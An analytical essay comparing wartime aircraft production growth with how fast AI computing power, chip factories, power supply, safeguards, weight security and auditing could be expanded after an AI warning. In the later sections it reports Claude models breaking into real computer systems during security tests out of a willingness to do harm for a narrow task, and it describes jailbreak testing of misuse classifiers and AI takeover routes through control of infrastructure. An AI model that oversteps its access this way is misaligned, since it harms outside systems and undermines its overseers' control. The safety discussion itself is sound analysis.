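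| Aircraft and plant | Hours, January 1943 | Hours, January 1944 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-17 bomber, Boeing, Seattle | 35,400 | 18,600 | 47% |
| B-24 bomber, Consolidated, San Diego | 24,800 | 14,500 | 42% |
| B-25 bomber, North American, Inglewood | 14,800 | 10,700 | 28% |
| C-54 transport, Douglas, Santa Monica | 142,100 | 62,600 | 56% |
| P-47 fighter, Republic, Farmingdale | 22,200 | 9,100 | 59% |

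These hours include subcontracted work, so the plants didn't achieve the savings just by sending work elsewhere.

The figures don't show that experience caused the savings. Cumulative output can only go up, so it rises along with anything else that improves over time, such as machinery or the quality of the drawings. The government also had good reason to give more orders to the better plants. Those plants would then have both the most experience and the highest productivity, even if experience had not made them more productive.

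Ilzetzki found signs of this problem. Production lines that had built up more output than others were already more productive in the twelve months before, and their relative productivity afterwards, if anything, declined.

### Using changes in strategy to test the effect of orders

The Army Air Forces made every aircraft manufacturer file monthly reports. Ilzetzki, an economist at the London School of Economics, used them to follow 61 plants that made 83 models, or 204 combinations of plant and model. The reports list the direct labour that went into the last aircraft delivered each month for each combination, and the floor space in use at each plant, which he used to measure capital. He then calculated *total factor productivity*, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, with labour weighted two-thirds and capital one-third.

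Ilzetzki then needed to isolate changes in demand that had nothing to do with how well a particular plant was run. Economists call a variable that does this an *instrument*. He sorted the aircraft into six broad types, such as bombers, fighters and trainers. His instrument for each production line was the national output of the same type on all other lines.

The reasoning is that military strategy decided how many fighters the country wanted, while efficiency might decide which plant built them. In August 1943, for example, 60 of the 376 bombers on a raid against Schweinfurt were lost beyond the range of their fighter escort. Commanders became convinced that bombers needed escorts all the way, which supported the demand for fighters. Efficient and badly run fighter plants would both get more orders. If productivity then rises more at fighter plants than at other plants, the extra demand is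 a likely cause.

This argument fails if something else helped all the fighter plants at the same time, such as a better supply of engines. Ilzetzki tried to account for that by controlling for the progress of other production lines that used the same engine maker, and he reached the same conclusion.

In the 2023 working paper, productivity rose by about a third of a per cent within a year for each extra per cent of demand. Ilzetzki (2024), in *Learning by Necessity*, the published version, raised this to about half a per cent:

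| Plants | Rise in total factor productivity after 12 months, per 1% more demand |
|---|---|
| All plants | 0.50% |
| Plants with more spare capacity at the start | 0.27% |
| Plants with less spare capacity at the start | 0.50% |
| All plants, without the instrument | 0.02% |

The margin of error on the first figure runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.7, so the earlier estimate could still be right. (The figure for all plants should lie between the two groups and instead sits at the top of the range. With margins this wide, that isn't very surprising.)

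The last row is more of a problem because it shows almost no effect of demand, whereas a plain comparison should exaggerate the effect if the government favoured good plants. Ilzetzki suggests that officials may also have steered orders towards places with spare labour, where plants were less productive. That is plausible, since the War Manpower Commission wanted to move work away from crowded labour markets. But then the result depends almost entirely on the instrument.

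### Why crowded plants gained more

Ilzetzki calls his main finding "learning by necessity". He measured a plant's capacity use by dividing the hours it worked by the hours it would have worked if its busiest shift had run around the clock. The median plant reached 52 per cent at the end of 1942, compared with about 35 per cent in normal times. Plants whose capacity use was above the median early in the war gained nearly twice as much productivity from the same rise in demand as other plants did.

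A plant that is idle in the evenings can meet a new order by adding a shift. If it already runs long shifts and pays overtime, extra hours are expensive or impossible to add, so its managers have more to gain from changing how the work is done.

The crowded plants responded more strongly to a given increase in demand, but they didn't improve faster over the war as a whole. They were also older, averaging about eleven years compared with five for the others, and the difference in response may have arisen because older plants had better managers. The difference remained when Ilzetzki controlled for age, but in the published version the instrument predicts demand only weakly once age is included, so this check isn't very convincing.

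Line production was the best known of several ways plants could improve. Before the war, mechanics gathered the parts in one place and built the aircraft from the floor up, adjusting pieces as they went. A Ford executive who visited Consolidated's San Diego factory thought workers put its bomber together "as a tailor would cut and fit a suit of clothes". Line production required parts that fitted without adjustment, a fixed sequence of operations, and scheduling that kept any part of the line from running ahead of the rest. At the Martin company in Baltimore, a conveyor line had halved the labour on some subassemblies by October 1941.

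Ilzetzki's team searched newspapers and company reports for such changes and found them at nearly half the plants by the end of the war. Plants that had built more aircraft were more likely to adopt new methods a year later, but only if they had started short of capacity. This evidence is weaker than the productivity estimates because it doesn't use the instrument and newspapers may have covered big, busy plants more.

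Aircraft makers also sent more work to other factories. The share of labour that the median plant outsourced rose from 10 to 30 per cent during the war, and crowded plants outsourced more when demand rose. It is less clear whether this raised productivity. Many executives told Lilley and his colleagues that subcontracting was more trouble than it was worth, because subcontractors needed so much supervision.

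Companies also tried to reduce absenteeism. The median plant was losing about 7 per cent of its working hours to absence by the end of 1943, and 26 per cent of Boeing's employees stayed away on the day after Christmas that year. Companies paid for childcare and buses, sent nurses to absent workers' homes, and held prize draws for people with perfect attendance. When demand rose, absenteeism increased less at plants where people already worked long hours, which may mean that these measures helped. But the productivity figures count only hours actually worked, so better attendance would raise them only indirectly, for example by reducing disruptions on the line.

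(The sizes of these effects are hard to believe. The working paper has crowded plants outsourcing an extra ten percentage points of their labour after a 1 per cent rise in demand. At that rate, a 10 per cent rise would send out all of the work. The direction of the effect is more credible than the number.)

Ilzetzki found almost no connection between a plant's productivity growth and employment at its modification centre, which suggests that the factories did not save labour by leaving more of the work to those centres.

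### How much did the Liberty shipyards learn?

The Liberty shipyards are the classic example of learning by experience. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used National Archives records of the yards' investment and the quality of their ships. He found that the estimated rate of learning was sensitive to whether the estimate accounted for added capital. Ilzetzki reads the study as showing that more capital per worker explains a large part of the shipyards' gains.

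Earlier studies could easily have missed this. The Richmond yard was adding equipment while it finished ships, and it eventually saved about 225,000 hours of labour per ship. If new cranes and welding machines would have saved 100,000 of those hours (an invented figure) even with a completely inexperienced workforce, then experience could have saved at most 125,000. A learning curve fitted only to labour and the number of ships would still attribute all 225,000 to experience.

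Thompson also concluded that the yards achieved part of the measured gain by lowering quality. A yard that rushes its welding looks more productive because the hours later spent repairing the ship aren't counted as hours spent building it. The hull fractures partly fit this explanation.

These objections weaken the aircraft study less. Ilzetzki measured floor space directly, and when he also allowed for spending on equipment, the effect of demand on productivity was 0.55 per cent instead of 0.50. The reports count each major design change as a new model, so a plant could not appear to improve just by switching to a simpler aircraft. The reports would not, however, reveal every case of careless work.

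### Did manufacturing as a whole become less productive?

The economist Alexander Field thinks the war made American manufacturing less productive. In the table below, the growth rates for 1929–41 and 1941–48 come from *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field 2025), and the rates for the war years come from *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field 2023).

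| Period | Yearly growth of total factor productivity in manufacturing |
|---|---|
| 1929–41 | +3.05% |
| 1941–44 | −3.7% |
| 1941–45 | −5.1% |
| 1941–48 | −1.4% |

At these rates, productivity was nearly a fifth lower in 1945 than in 1941, and still about 9 per cent lower in 1948. In *The impact of the Second World War on US productivity growth*, Field (2008) had already found that productivity grew unusually slowly between 1941 and 1948 across the private economy outside farming.

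Field blames sudden changes in what factories made. Companies stopped making goods they knew well and started on weapons they had never built. They also faced shortages, hoarding of materials and intermittent production. Much of what they learned applied only to a single product, and they stopped making most of those products when the war ended.

The figure for 1941–48 is the most reliable, because it compares two years in which factories mostly made civilian goods. But it reflects the war's lasting effects more than how well a bomber plant ran in 1944. Field estimates that manufacturing capital grew by 6.75 per cent a year over the period, partly because the government had built so many plants. He gives capital a weight of 0.3, so output had to grow by about 2 per cent a year to keep up with the extra capital. Labour productivity hardly grew. Equipment designed for weapons would have had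 limited use in 1948, however efficient it had been during the war.

The wartime figures are less reliable, as Field accepts. To measure real output, he has to remove the effect of price changes, but about 40 per cent of manufacturing in 1944 was munitions, which had no ordinary market price. Field uses the prices of consumer goods instead. A price index for defence goods that the government calculated decades later shows prices falling during the war. If that index is right, factories produced more than Field's figures imply, and productivity fell less or may even have risen. Field replies that the alternatives are worse. Wartime officials assumed that munitions prices were flat. More than half of the Federal Reserve's index of industrial production in 1944 was based on hours worked, marked up by a guess at productivity growth, so using it to measure productivity would be circular. Robert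 Gordon, another economist who has studied the government's wartime plants, remains sceptical of Field's conclusion.

### How both findings can be true

Field explains the apparent conflict with an imaginary economy that makes only heavy bombers. It builds B-24s, retools, and then builds the larger B-29, which in reality cost about three times as much on average. Here is a version with invented hours. The first B-24 takes 90,000 hours and the last takes 30,000. The first B-29 takes 200,000 hours and the last takes 90,000. Anyone who watched the factory in almost any month would have seen it becoming more productive. Whether it was more productive at the end depends on how many B-24s a B-29 is worth:

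| One B-29 counts as | Final hours per B-24 equivalent | Productivity compared with the last B-24 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 B-24s | 45,000 | Down by a third |
| 3 B-24s | 30,000 | No change |
| 4 B-24s | 22,500 | Up by a third |

The B-29 flew further than the B-24, carried more and had a pressurized cabin, but nobody can say exactly how many B-24s one B-29 should count as. The wartime totals depend heavily on the number chosen.

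Ilzetzki avoids this question by comparing each model at each plant only with itself. The method therefore measures the improvement during a production run but not the setback when the plant changes to a new model, which is central to Field's argument. It also compares plants within the same month, so it would miss a steel shortage that slowed all of them equally. Ilzetzki's results can be right about aircraft plants even if Field is right about manufacturing as a whole.

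### What this means for lead times

Pressure probably helped aircraft plants produce more once they were running, and it may have shortened some ramp-ups. If Ilzetzki's estimate of half a per cent also held for a very large increase in demand, which is a big assumption, a plant that doubled its output would need only about 41 per cent more labour and floor space. At 0.27 per cent, the figure for plants with more spare capacity, it would need about 66 per cent more. The plant would still have to find a lot of extra workers and space, and the productivity gain takes up to a year to arrive.

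The industry's totals also show how much it relied on expansion. From January 1942 to the peak, its labour and floor space grew about 2.5 times and its monthly output of aircraft about 3.5 times. On a proportional basis, the extra workers and space account for nearly three-quarters of the growth in the number of aircraft, but rather less than half of the growth in their total weight, which was much larger. Productivity was therefore very important to the growth in weight, but less important to the growth in number.

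This evidence doesn't show whether pressure shortened the wait for a first aircraft. The reports can't include labour per aircraft for a plant that hasn't finished one, and Ilzetzki left out the few production lines that ran for less than six months or made fewer than 100 aircraft. His data do contain one useful lead time, because spending on buildings was most closely related to the floor space in use nine months later. In the meantime, managers under pressure could reorganize the space they already had, which wasn't possible at a new plant.

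## How fast could computing power be expanded after an AI warning?

A government could probably take control of a lot of computing power within weeks or months of an AI warning, because the chips already exist and their owners could use them for other work. Adding to the supply would take much longer. A new factory for advanced chips takes three to five years to reach full production, while the average wartime aircraft plant took 31 months.

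Safety researchers need extra computing power for experiments on large models, and defenders could use it to run AI that finds and fixes software flaws before attackers exploit them. A company that has one AI system check everything another one does needs computing power for both. But the same chips can train a more dangerous model. Unlike a wartime bomber plant, which could not start making bombers for Germany, a data centre built for safety research could switch to training new models almost at once. Extra computing power is therefore only useful if somebody controls what people do with it.

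### Reassigning chips that already exist

AI computing power is usually measured in *H100-equivalents*. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Some of those chips had not yet been installed, so perhaps 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running.

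The five best-supplied AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the main AI labs inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the 16 million chips. The others ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and much else. If a government diverted a tenth of the 16 million to safety work, it would have 1.6 million chips, about as many as OpenAI had for all its work.

Reassigning existing chips would be like converting car factories to war production, but easier, because a chip that has been ranking Instagram posts can run a safety experiment without new tooling. Companies already reassign chips through commercial deals. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre in Memphis with the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips.

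Officials would have few owners to deal with. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But there were also few big carmakers in World War II, and they resisted converting to war production for more than a year. Reassigning chips would also take them away from paying customers, and a government could reassign only the chips that already existed.

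### Lead times for new hardware

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the advanced chips that Nvidia and AMD sell. According to TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up production. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said there are "no shortcuts" in this process.

| Item | Clock starts at | Clock stops at | Time |
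|---|---|---|---|
| New chip factory | Start of building | Factory built | 2 to 3 years |
| New chip factory | Factory built | End of ramp-up | 1 to 2 years |
| New packaging method | Pilot line, April 2026 | Production | About 2 years |
| Gas turbine | Reservation, July 2026 | Delivery in 2031 | 4½ to 5½ years |
| Large data centre | Start of construction | Completion | 2 to 3 years |
| Chips for a data centre | Delivery | In use | Weeks to 3 months |

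TSMC's second factory in Arizona again shows that a finished building is a poor sign of production. Construction was complete by April 2026, but TSMC planned to start volume production only in the second half of 2027. By October it had moved the start up to the third quarter of 2027, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of a later investor call. Even so, volume production will start at least 15 months after the building was finished.

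Here too, the measured time depends on the event it is counted from. At the October call, TSMC announced another factory in Tainan, with production due in the first half of 2028. That is only 15 to 20 months after the announcement, faster than Wei's rule allows. TSMC may have begun the work before announcing it, and volume production starts well before a ramp-up ends.

Money isn't the main limit on expanding chip production. TSMC plans to spend $60 to $64 billion in 2026 and has nearly 25 projects under way. It still expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, and the machines that make chips are also in short supply, according to 박's (2026) report on the same TSMC call, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*. A shortage of machine tools similarly held back aircraft engine production in World War II. Slow environmental permits and a lack of skilled construction workers also slow TSMC's expansion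 in the United States, according to Quartz (2026). A government could waive the permits in an emergency, but it would still have to train the workers.

TSMC can get some extra output from its existing factories. It is converting equipment from an older generation of chips to a newer one, and it is closing two old factories to free up space. A government might want it to go further and stop making phone chips, as the carmakers stopped making cars in 1942. In early 2026, phones brought in 26 per cent of TSMC's revenue and high-performance computing, which includes AI, brought in 61 per cent. If every phone line could switch, output for high-performance computing would rise by about 40 per cent, but this is a crude upper estimate because many of the lines would not suit AI chips. American priority laws would not directly bind TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so Washington would have to negotiate.

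A finished AI chip also needs advanced packaging, which joins it to stacks of fast memory. In April 2026, TSMC was building a pilot line for a new packaging method and expected production a couple of years later. By then, memory prices had risen enough to hurt sales of PCs and cheaper phones. Memory is also made in chip factories, so a new memory factory would more likely take years than months.

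Electricity is another bottleneck. GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines for power stations, had a backlog of 116 gigawatts in July 2026 and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Turbine prices have risen 50 per cent (Ehsan 2026, *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%*). The big makers are expanding production, and the shortage has brought Ansaldo Energia back to the American market (Patel 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). A data centre with its own turbines still needs transformers, which manufacturers also build largely to order.

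The data centre itself is the easiest part to speed up. Builders often plan to finish sites of 300 megawatts or more in two or three years, according to the National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI*. But Berg and Ho (2025) point out in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that xAI built Colossus in just over four months, when 16 months would normally be very impressive. The four months don't include the time suppliers spent making the chips.

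### The pace without a warning

Computing power is already growing quickly. The amount that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to an October 2026 estimate by Epoch AI. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and the apparent slowdown may just be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

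These figures are for new capacity. The total stock of computing power grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

TSMC's overall capacity has historically grown by less than 10 per cent a year. AI computing power can grow much faster because AI chips take up a rising share of TSMC's output and newer chips are more powerful. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, for example, the number of TPUs (AI chips designed by Google) that Broadcom shipped rose by 65 per cent, while the total computing power of those shipments doubled.

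If AI computing power grew 2.6-fold a year, the world would have almost seven times as much of it two years after a warning, even if governments did nothing. A chip factory begun on the day of the warning would barely be finished by then, so new factories would help only with a danger that lasted several years.

### What could an "AI Manhattan Project" do by the end of 2027?

In July 2025 Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, estimated that the United States could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of 2027 if the government pooled private companies' chips and spent as much, relative to GDP, as it had on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. That is some 10,000 times as many operations as it took to train GPT-4.

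One of their two methods starts from the money:

$$0.8 \times (1 + 1.3 + 1.3^2) \times (2.44 \times 10^{11}) \times (2.2 \times 10^{10}) \times t \times 0.4 \times 2 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{29}$$

The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80 per cent of it on hardware. A dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second in the first year and 30 per cent more in each later year. The run lasts 100 days, or *t* = 8.64 million seconds, and the chips achieve 40 per cent of their peak speed. The final 2 accounts for the chips working twice as fast with less precise numbers.

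The $244 billion is based on Apollo's peak share of GDP, 0.8 per cent. Using the Manhattan Project's peak share, 0.4 per cent, would halve the result. The second method extrapolates Nvidia's sales to 27 million H100-equivalents in the United States and gives 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

Berg and Ho thought the project would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City's average use. They expected this to be manageable because developers already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could also use the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first, much as the Manhattan Project used its AAA rating.

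They also point out that some steps can't overlap. Developers normally run smaller experiments before a very large training run, and these take time however many chips are available. They suggest this may be partly why GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than expected. A war over Taiwan could also cut off the supply of chips.

As of late 2026, the forecast's chip requirement looks attainable. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year from 20 million H100-equivalents, it will reach about 135 million by the end of 2027, and the project would need a fifth of that. Money is even less of a problem, since companies' spending on AI hardware and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, about four times the Apollo-sized budget.

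Berg and Ho's electricity estimate looks too low. Their figures imply 0.27 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, but OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 1.1 kilowatts each. Even if chips became 40 per cent more efficient in each of the next two years, as Berg and Ho assumed, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 15 gigawatts.

New gas turbines could hardly fill that gap by 2027, although a priority order could move the project up the queue. Other buyers would then wait longer, because fifteen gigawatts is about 13 per cent of GE Vernova's backlog. Taking electricity from existing power stations would be quicker. Berg and Ho suggested this for a site in Abilene, Texas, where companies already planned 3.4 gigawatts. On the higher estimate, the site would need roughly another 8 per cent of the state's generating capacity, rather than the 2 or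 3 per cent Berg and Ho gave.

Fitting everything on one site would be harder still. In mid-2026 the largest known AI data centre had about 700,000 H100-equivalents. The record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that pace would reach 27 million in three years. The project could spread the work over many sites to avoid bringing so much electricity to one place.

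The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The forecast run is 400 times larger, and at the usual growth of about fivefold a year, that increase takes nearly four years. A project that began at the end of 2026 would have one year, in which it might gather the chips but probably could not also complete the test runs and the 100-day training run.

Berg and Ho estimate that pooling chips would by itself give the largest project four or five times as much computing power. This suggests that most of the early gain would come from reassigning chips rather than making more. The project they describe is meant to train a far more powerful model, which may be what a government should most avoid after an AI warning.

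### What wartime growth rates leave out

Another Epoch AI study, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), looked at how quickly factories responded to past surges in demand. The figures show how many times larger output became each year, before and after the shock. The last column divides the second figure by the first.

| Case | Before | After | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
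| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| US fighters, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| Small camera-guided drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |

Denain and Rivière conclude that such shocks accelerated growth by 1.4 to 2.2 times "in the most comparable cases". That range excludes the highest case, rubber, and the lowest, drones. Excluding both hardly changes the middle of the range, but it makes the record look more consistent than it was. Drones are also an odd case to exclude because they are one of the five kinds of robot in the study.

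Output grew in all six cases. A fair sample would also include programmes that got urgent orders and failed, such as the Higgins aircraft factory, which produced only two transports. In their notes, the authors discuss some more distant cases, including satellites and Covid-era shortages, and they say it's unclear whether their main cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic for robots.

If the range held for AI chips, the growth of new capacity would rise from 2.5-fold a year to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold, a doubling every five to seven months. This is probably too optimistic. The American economy of 1940 had idle workers and factories, whereas chipmakers already face a demand shock and have little spare capacity. The present 2.5-fold growth may be closer to the rate after a mobilization than the rate before one.

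A growth rate also hides the wait before growth speeds up. Suppose chipmakers add 100 units of computing power a year at the time of the warning, and that the emergency eventually doubles their growth from 2.5-fold to fivefold:

| Years after warning | No change | Faster at once | Faster after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| 2 | 625 | 2,500 | 625 |
| 3 | 1,563 | 12,500 | 3,125 |

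If new factories take two years to build, the emergency has no effect on output for those two years, and output in the third year is a quarter of what you would expect from the growth rate alone. Synthetic rubber output, for example, grew more than fourfold a year on average between 1941 and 1944, but was still tiny in 1942.

Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Refitting an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months. After allowing for construction time and scarce parts, they lowered their estimate of humanoid robot production in 2030 from 10–30 million a year to a plausible 5–10 million.

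The Chinese figure rests largely on Tesla's Shanghai plant, which went from ground-breaking to trial production in eight months. That covers only the time to the first unit, not the ramp-up that followed. The figure also doesn't apply to chips, because chip factories work in nanometres, while Denain and Rivière note that robot parts need precision in micrometres and no clean rooms. Even TSMC, which has more experience than anyone, needs two to three years for a chip factory.

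### Could AI speed up industry itself?

Some researchers expect AI to make industry grow far faster than it ever has. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, describes three stages. AI first directs human workers, for example by watching through phone cameras and giving advice. Robots then build more robots and factories. Eventually very small machines build almost anything.

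Forethought estimates that the gain from the first stage would be about tenfold, multiplying a doubling from better workers, a tripling from better-run firms and another doubling from people who move into manual work. This seems high, because the best firms may owe part of their lead to better machines, which advice can't supply, and twice as many workers would need more machines too. In the war, the best aircraft plants roughly halved their labour per aircraft in a year, on production lines that were already running.

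The argument for the second stage is stronger. In 2022 American manufacturing produced value equal to about half that of its physical capital. If factories made only more factories, their capital could therefore double in roughly two years. Forethought thinks round-the-clock work and better management would cut this to a year or less.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) reaches a similar figure through a much more detailed calculation. It uses official tables of what 398 American industries buy from one another to find the fastest rate at which a fully automated economy could reproduce itself. With allowances for robots, costlier mining and construction delays, the rate is 0.59 a year if factories run day and night. At that rate, the economy would double in 1.2 years (the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 0.59).

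But today's economy could not start growing at that speed, because machinery makes up about 1 per cent of its output and the fastest-growing economy would need 17 per cent. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the shift to more machinery and finds that energy output could not double within the first two years. With realistic construction times, the first doubling takes about four years and the next roughly half as long. Converting existing buildings and equipment saves a few months at most, since most are already in use or, like housing, poorly suited to making machines.

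These four years start at full automation, when robots can already do all physical work. Companies built only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A warning could easily come years before full automation, and so before the model's four years begin.

AI could help sooner with delays that come from design and planning. Ford's engineers had to redraw the whole B-24 before they could make its tooling, and AI could probably do much of that kind of work in far less time. It could also do some of the work of managers and engineers, who were in short supply at wartime plants. But manufacturers would still have to wait for buildings to go up, machines to arrive and test production to reveal faults.

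There is also a good reason not to take the fastest route. Forethought notes that many ways for AI to overthrow humanity depend on controlling new physical infrastructure, and that faster industrial growth would supply more energy and computing power for still stronger AI. A government that had just received an AI warning might therefore allow only weaker AI systems, which it understood better, to direct industry, and accept slower growth.

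## How fast could trained staff and safeguards be put in place after an AI warning?

An AI company could switch on some safeguards within days of a warning if it already had them working. Thorough security would probably take more than a year. Some of the safeguards that matter most don't exist yet, and nobody knows how long they would take to invent.

Wartime factory times are a poor guide to how fast software safeguards could be put in place. A company that has finished a filter for dangerous requests can copy it to all its servers almost at once, whereas an average aircraft plant took 13 months to ramp up, though running the filter uses some computing power. Software still has a time to first unit, because somebody has to write the filter and check that it works.

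The best record of these times comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which publishes dated safety goals and notes when it meets them. Several of the dates below are from its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

| Safeguard | Clock starts at | Clock stops at | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes after break-ins by Claude models | Anthropic reports the incidents, 30 July 2026 | It describes its first changes, 31 August 2026 | 1 |
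| Prototype for tracing output to a model | Work under way, 2 April 2026 | Prototype finished, 30 September 2026 | 6 |
| Automated attacks on its own filters | Anthropic sets the goal, 19 February 2026 | It meets the goal, 6 October 2026 | 7½ |
| Outside auditors at six companies | Companies sign an accord, 29 September 2026 | Deadline for hiring, 31 December 2026 | 3 |
| Broad security improvements | On the list of goals, 5 May 2026 | Target date, 1 July 2027 | 14 |

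The last two rows are plans and could be delayed. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has met its goals, and it may have started work on some of them before announcing them.

### Software that already works

A *misuse classifier* is a filter that blocks harmful requests, such as requests for help with biological weapons. *Jailbreaks* are prompts worded to get past it. Anthropic used to look for weak points mainly by paying outsiders for jailbreaks. In February 2026 it set out to build an internal method at least as good as all those outsiders combined.

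It compared the resulting automated system with the outsiders on eight questions and three generations of classifier. In all 24 combinations the system matched or beat the best human submission, and it did so in 24 to 48 hours, while the outsiders had taken weeks to months. After a warning, a company with such a system could test a new filter in two days. A company without one might need most of a year to build it. (The comparison covered only classifiers for biological weapons.)

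Finding weaknesses in a classifier is quicker than fixing them. In late November, almost eight weeks after the system was finished, Anthropic was still holding back the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers weren't good enough, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

The incidents in the table show a similar gap. Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests because a contractor's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Within about a month, Anthropic changed some of its security and training practices. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also attributes the break-ins to motivated reasoning by the models and to their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both problems in reports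 on earlier models but had not managed to remove them before the incidents.

### Securing the weights

A model's *weights* are the numbers set during training. A thief who copies them has the model without its developer's filters. Protecting the weights means changing networks, hardware, buildings and the way researchers work, and one neglected weak point can let a thief in despite the other changes.

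In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) planned to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. It also thought that AI might fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. The broad security programme was not among the goals the company expected to have reached by then. On these dates, the models could become worth stealing to the world's best-equipped spies about half a year before the July 2027 target.

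The strictest protection is to cut the most sensitive systems off from outside networks. Anthropic planned to finish a first study of this by 15 May, but postponed it to 30 September because it wanted the same resources for the broad programme. Presumably it was short of security engineers, and a bigger budget could not have supplied them by May. At that point the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. It seems to have become more hopeful by October, when it had run some of its work in prototype isolated environments and expected to isolate some systems soon. It had put little effort into physical security, such as guarding buildings.

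The prototype for tracing output went better. Anthropic had a version running on its production systems after six months. It checks that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights, so the company would notice if an intruder had altered the weights.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had taken the more costly step of postponing *pretraining*, the first and usually longest stage of training, for its next model. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces the passage.

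Anthropic was at first willing to wait six weeks, but we can't infer from that how long the work takes. Amodei has said the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January. Judging by a security programme of 14 months, six weeks is probably enough for little more than the most urgent repairs. One reader commented under StanislavKrym's post that the company might have been between training runs anyway. Outsiders can't easily rule that out, though Amodei would be taking a considerable risk if his staff knew it was true.

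### Testing that takes calendar time

Automation has cut some tests from months to days, but others take as long as the activity they measure. To find out whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work, testers have to wait while beginners do the work, and more money can't speed up steps such as growing cells. The plutonium project faced the same kind of delay because its fuel had to lose radioactivity before anyone could process it.

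Anthropic warned in its roadmap that there might not be enough time before a new model's release to complete interpretability tests, which examine the model's internal workings. It also lets its staff use a new model temporarily before the full assessment is complete. Requiring every test to be finished before anyone uses a model would therefore delay the company's research as well as its sales.

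Amodei proposes a law that would allow time for testing. It would bar a model with significantly greater capabilities from helping to improve later models for an initial period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days", which a government agency could extend. He wants to prevent AI systems from building successive generations of AI without people understanding the results. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

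### Auditors, officials and laws

Government and industry can agree on safeguards quickly when both are alarmed, as they did in the White House accord of September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it.

| Date | Step | Days from signing |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2026 | President Trump and the companies sign | 0 |
| By 15 October 2026 | Task force adopts its charter | 16 |
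| 3 December 2026 | Companies agree to deadlines | 65 |
| 31 December 2026 | Internal safety teams and outside auditors due | 93 |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards for internal controls due | 124 |

The charter's date comes from Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. More than two months passed before the accord had any deadlines, and it has no penalties for missing them, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, covers the December meeting.

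Hiring an auditor is also only the first step in an audit. Under the January dates, also reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards for internal controls are due. The auditors may usefully spend that month getting to know the companies, but they can't yet check anyone against the standards.

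Outside evaluators reached Anthropic about as quickly. Amodei called in September for evaluators with the same access as employees, and by the end of November the company was hosting people from SecureBio, the consultancy Accenture and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. These organizations already employed trained staff. If all six companies want such people at once, they will partly be taking them from one another, much as wartime factories competed for toolmakers. Companies can also retrain their own staff, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety.

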